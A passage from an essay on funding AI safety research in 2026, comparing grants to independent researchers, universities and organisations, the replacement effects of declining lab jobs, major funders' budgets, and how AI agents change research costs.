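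These costs are rough. The figure for independent researchers comes partly from Manifund, a website where chosen experts (regrantors) decide how to give away donors' money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $20,000 for three months of full-time software work and $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety. At those rates, a year would cost $80,000 or $128,000. Marius Hobbhahn suggested the nonprofit figure in 2023 for a new group's first year, including computing and an office, and the cost has probably risen since.

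University projects vary most. The Alignment Project's 60 grants average about £450,000 ($600,000), but many projects involve several people and can last up to two years.

Anthropic's fellowship gives some idea of the computing costs that an independent grant leaves out. Its current stipend of $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000 over a full year, and its computing budget to $180,000. An independent researcher who needed $100,000 to live on and the same amount of computing would cost $280,000. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* lists a stipend of $2,100 a week for the fellowship. If that is an earlier figure, the fellowship has become more generous.

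Access to unreleased models is harder to get than computing power. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and Betley's group trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service. But studying a model before its release, or watching how its behaviour changes during training, requires the company's permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has "priority access to top models", according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and some nonprofits that evaluate models have agreements with labs. An unknown researcher has little chance of getting such an agreement.

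Public money also comes with conditions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that any limits on publication depend on the project and the funder. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, so somebody has to cover the first month's costs. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends. A personal grant paid upfront would avoid these conditions, though it may run out sooner.

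### Who should do which research

When OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, it wrote that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". In economics, a lab has a comparative advantage in a kind of research if it gives up less other work to do it than outside researchers would, which is different from being better at it.

Suppose a lab team can produce ten units of theory a year or ten units of experiments on frontier models, while an outside team can produce four units of theory or one of experiments. The lab is better at both, but it gives up one unit of experiments for each unit of theory it produces, and the outsiders give up only a quarter of one. So it makes sense for the outsiders to do the theory.

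OpenAI thinks labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and wants outsiders to test different assumptions and work on more basic questions. One reason is that research that doesn't depend on today's methods will matter more if those methods stop working. This division of work fits alignment's record, in which outsiders did well with small experiments on public models. But OpenAI's argument applies equally to a professor and someone working at home, so it doesn't help a donor choose between them.

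Hobbhahn would rather see outsiders employed by organisations than working independently. In 2023, when he had just started Apollo Research, he argued that the field needed more organisations because existing ones were rejecting many people who could do useful work. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. He sees independent research as only a stopgap, because few people with a family or an established career will risk it and most people work better in a team.

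Hobbhahn based his estimate on impressions of hiring rounds, and he acknowledged that founding an organisation had biased him. Some people objected that the field was short of good research plans and experienced mentors, so new organisations would have nobody to lead them. He replied that people can learn to lead, that a new group could start by repeating and extending other people's work, and that its staff could look for jobs elsewhere if it failed.

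He also suggested starting with two to five people on a six-month grant, to see whether they work well together. In that case, grants to individuals and support for organisations are two stages of the same plan. For example, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, an alignment research group, got its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

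Manifund writes that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". This would be selection on the outcome if Manifund did not also publish its total funding, $5.1 million across 331 grants. If Timaeus alone has been worth more than that, and would not have started without the grant, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant failed. Whether Timaeus has been worth that much is a matter of judgement, because the $160 million measures a donor's confidence in Resolution, not the value of any research.

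Gavin Leech, who later co-founded Arb Research, made the case for universities in 2020. He argued that people in alignment overlooked how much academics contribute by working on related problems, such as making models more reliable or easier to understand. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, and assumed that their relevant work was 80% less useful than research aimed directly at alignment. Suppose 1% of the work of 90,000 academics is relevant. They would then contribute as much as 180 full-time alignment researchers:

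90,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 180

That would have been comparable to the whole dedicated field at the time. But the 1% is invented, and Leech had little confidence in his exact numbers. If related work is 98% less useful, the 180 falls to 18.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought Leech's discount was probably too small, because people working on other problems rarely solve alignment's core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70% of the useful work. He also noticed that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, but considered two contributions the dedicated field made in a single year to be more important.

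Much of this disagreement is about academics whose work helps alignment by accident. A donor can avoid that question by paying academics to work on alignment directly, as the Alignment Project does. John Wentworth expects large-scale government funding of this kind to attract many projects that only look relevant, because alignment has no reliable test of progress. Newcomers would then learn from weak work, and good researchers would have trouble finding each other.

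Others replied that universities already support specialised research that politicians don't understand, and that experiments can show fairly quickly whether some methods work. Wentworth answered that the most dangerous problems are the ones without quick feedback. His argument is a good reason to be careful about funding a lot of theory, but it applies as much to hundreds of independent grants as to university projects.

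### If someone turns down a lab job

A researcher who turns down a lab job to work independently should consider who would take the job instead. Suppose she would produce research worth 1.0 a year at the lab and 0.6 on her own. If the lab's next candidate would produce 0.9, the lab loses 0.1 and total output rises by 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1). If the next candidate would produce 0.3, the lab loses 0.7 and total output falls by 0.1 (0.6 − 0.7). Total output stays the same if the next candidate would produce 0.4.

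How much she can do alone depends on the subject. The table shows the gain or loss from independence, assuming she would produce 1.0 at the lab.

| What she would produce alone | Next candidate produces 0.3 | Next candidate produces 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (her work needs unreleased models) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 (she mostly needs time to think) | +0.2 | +0.8 |

So many capable people apply for junior lab jobs that if one declines, the next candidate is probably almost as good. Senior researchers who can lead a team are scarcer, so a lab may lose much more when one of them declines. But a senior researcher may also achieve more alone, so seniority doesn't determine whether a lab job is the better choice.

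The example assumes that the next candidate would otherwise contribute nothing. Suppose instead that he would produce 0.9 at the lab and 0.5 independently. The two of them then produce 1.5 in total whether she takes the job (1.0 + 0.5) or he does (0.6 + 0.9), even though she is better than he is in both places.

It also leaves out that the company pays for her year at the lab, while donors have to pay for her year alone. If the same donation would otherwise have produced research worth 0.5, the gain of 0.5 disappears. The lab may also hire everyone who is good enough, in which case nobody takes her place and her independence reduces the total value of research by 0.4. She might also learn enough at the lab to do much better independent work later, as Neel Nanda did after leaving Anthropic.

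Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raises the more serious concern that working at a lab may do harm. In an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that the labs' safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough. He acknowledged that lab staff have far more information and resources for doing good than the public has.

Suppose that anyone who does this job also helps the company release risky models sooner, and that this does 1.2 units of harm a year. Her year at the lab is then worth −0.2 (1.0 − 1.2). If she leaves and the lab replaces her with someone who produces 0.9, the total is 0.3 (0.6 + 0.9 − 1.2). Leaving still gains 0.5, as before, because the harm happens either way. If nobody replaces her, the harm stops and leaving gains 0.8.

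Bengio's argument is strongest if so many people leave that labs can't replace them, or if their departures persuade companies and governments to slow down. One person leaving quietly may have much less effect.

A replacement could also make things worse. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he described safety researchers who fear that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". A careless replacement might approve a model that a more careful person would have delayed, and one such decision could matter more than a year of papers.

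Neither Bengio nor Benton suggests working alone. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Benton chose an organisation that investigates the labs from outside, because he thinks the public can't see what happens inside them. Their arguments support paying for posts at organisations like these much more strongly than they support personal grants.

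### Who has money in 2026

Funders expect to give far more in 2026 than in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists these amounts for some of the largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

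The combined total rose from $490 million to $1.7 billion, although some money may be counted twice because funders sometimes give through each other. Coefficient Giving's total covers much more than technical research. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

Most of this money is unlikely to go to individuals. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, more than 40 times the LTFF's average. In 2026 it has been making larger grants and encouraging organisations to spend more on computing and salaries, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The $160 million for Resolution is its largest AI safety grant so far.

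Funders prefer large grants partly because grantmakers' time is limited. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to give away more than $30 million in the first year, according to its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. That would take 600 grants of $50,000, or more than two every working day, but only about 17 grants of average size. Even a grantmaker who thought small grants were better value would struggle to make enough of them.

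*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. Many people thought money was short when Hobbhahn made his case in 2023. It is now easier to find, at least for someone who can start an organisation, but perhaps not much easier for someone who wants to spend a year on a theorem.

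People without an institution can still apply to several funders:

| Funder | Usual amount | Can someone without an institution apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Yes, usually with a host organisation, but applications are closed |
| Coefficient Giving's career funding | Varies | Yes |
| Manifund's regrantors | About half of recent grants were $5,000 or less | Yes |
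| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Varies, from a $12 million pool | Only if an expert nominates them |
| Anthropic's fellowship | About $67,000 for four months, plus computing | Yes, but the work must fit Anthropic's priorities |

UK AISI welcomed applications to the Alignment Project from independent researchers and had no preference for larger teams, but its guidance required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organisation for the whole project. AISI offered to match some independent researchers with a host, deciding case by case. Independent researchers could also join someone else's project as consultants.

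Career changers had a harder time because the project asked applicants for evidence of past successful work in the field and would not pay for training. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%. That is close to the share of applicants who got an offer from MATS in summer 2026.

In February 2026, UK AISI planned to open another funding round that summer. It now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, but expects to offer more academic grants. An independent researcher who spent the spring preparing an application may have no programme to submit it to.

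Coefficient Giving's career funding is a better fit for newcomers because it is open to people starting a career in reducing catastrophic risks or moving into one from other work. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks, while keeping the final decision. The funding is mainly for starting a career, so someone who wants to remain independent for ten years would need another source.

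Manifund comes closest to a fund for individuals, but it is small. Its regrantors made 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, totalling about $2 million. Ten of these grants made up more than 40% of the money, and most of the ten went to organisations. Many of the smallest grants paid for things like travel to a conference, which can help an outsider meet possible collaborators but doesn't cover living costs.

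Even regrantors who want to fund individuals sometimes choose organisations. Hobbhahn had planned to support people studying scheming, but in December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to LessWrong's operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, because he thought it was worth supporting.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also funds independent researchers and academics. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that the organization considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has too little capacity to assess open applications. This saves time, but it makes the field even more insular by excluding people who don't know an expert.

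It is too soon to tell whether Anthropic's share sale has brought in new donors. The company went public on 19 November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Companies often bar employees from selling shares for some months after a listing, and newly rich people may take years to decide where to give.

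Coefficient Giving reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through investments as well as donations. This doesn't show that the share sale has created any new donors. If new donors do appear, they will need people to assess applications, which could worsen the shortage of grantmakers. Some of their money may also just raise the pay of researchers already in the field.

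### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the programming that once required a team. METR measures the longest tasks an AI model can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

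AI agents help outsiders because outsiders have always had trouble getting enough staff. Someone who knows what experiment to run can have an agent write the code, fix errors and draw the graphs. A self-taught theorist can test an idea without first finding an engineer to work for free. Agents can also point out mistakes in a draft, which might help with one of the problems lone inventors face, but they are a poor substitute for a colleague who knows which approaches have already failed.

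Once programming takes little time, the computing budget becomes the main limit on how many experiments a researcher can run. Suppose an experiment takes a month of programming and $5,000 of computing. A researcher can then run 12 experiments a year for $60,000. If AI agents reduce the programming to a tenth of a month, the researcher has time for 120, but these would cost $600,000. With only $60,000, the researcher can still run just 12 and will finish in about five weeks.

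A lab that can pay for all 120 experiments gains ten times as much from the same agents, so the gap between labs and outsiders could grow even though both have better tools. Labs can also use their own models before releasing them. For experimental work, a donor may now do more good by adding $50,000 to a researcher's computing budget than by paying for an assistant.

Choosing experiments well makes a small computing budget go further, and agents have become good at this too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, had a separate coding agent run them, and drew conclusions. It used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

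At that rate, $60,000 would achieve about as much as $138,000 spent by the best of those experts. That would help outsiders with little money but hurt anyone whose main contribution is a talent for picking the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn set the tasks themselves, so their result is weaker evidence about whether a model would identify an important question that nobody had asked.

Junior research jobs are the most exposed to automation. Newcomers often start by repeating a published experiment, extending it to another model or building a new test. Hobbhahn recommended this kind of work for new organisations in 2023, but an AI agent can now do much of it. Repeating experiments is still useful, especially since so little alignment research is independently checked, but it no longer requires paying someone for a year.

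This also changes the replacement example. If an agent does most of a junior researcher's work, the lab's next candidate will probably do almost as well, so the lab loses little when someone declines the job. But a donor could also spend an independent researcher's grant on agents and computing, so the 0.6 she produces alone should count only what she adds beyond what that money would have produced without her.

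She may still add a lot. If an agent completes a task only half the time, someone has to tell which results are right. People can check the answers to METR's 27-hour tasks, but a claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to verify. People who can judge such claims, or think of better ways to test them, should become more valuable as agents produce more research.

Most researchers learned to judge research well by spending years on the junior work that agents are taking over. If donors and labs stop paying for that work, fewer people may learn this skill. Donors could instead pay newcomers to check agents' results alongside an experienced researcher, but this would demand more of mentors, who are already scarce.
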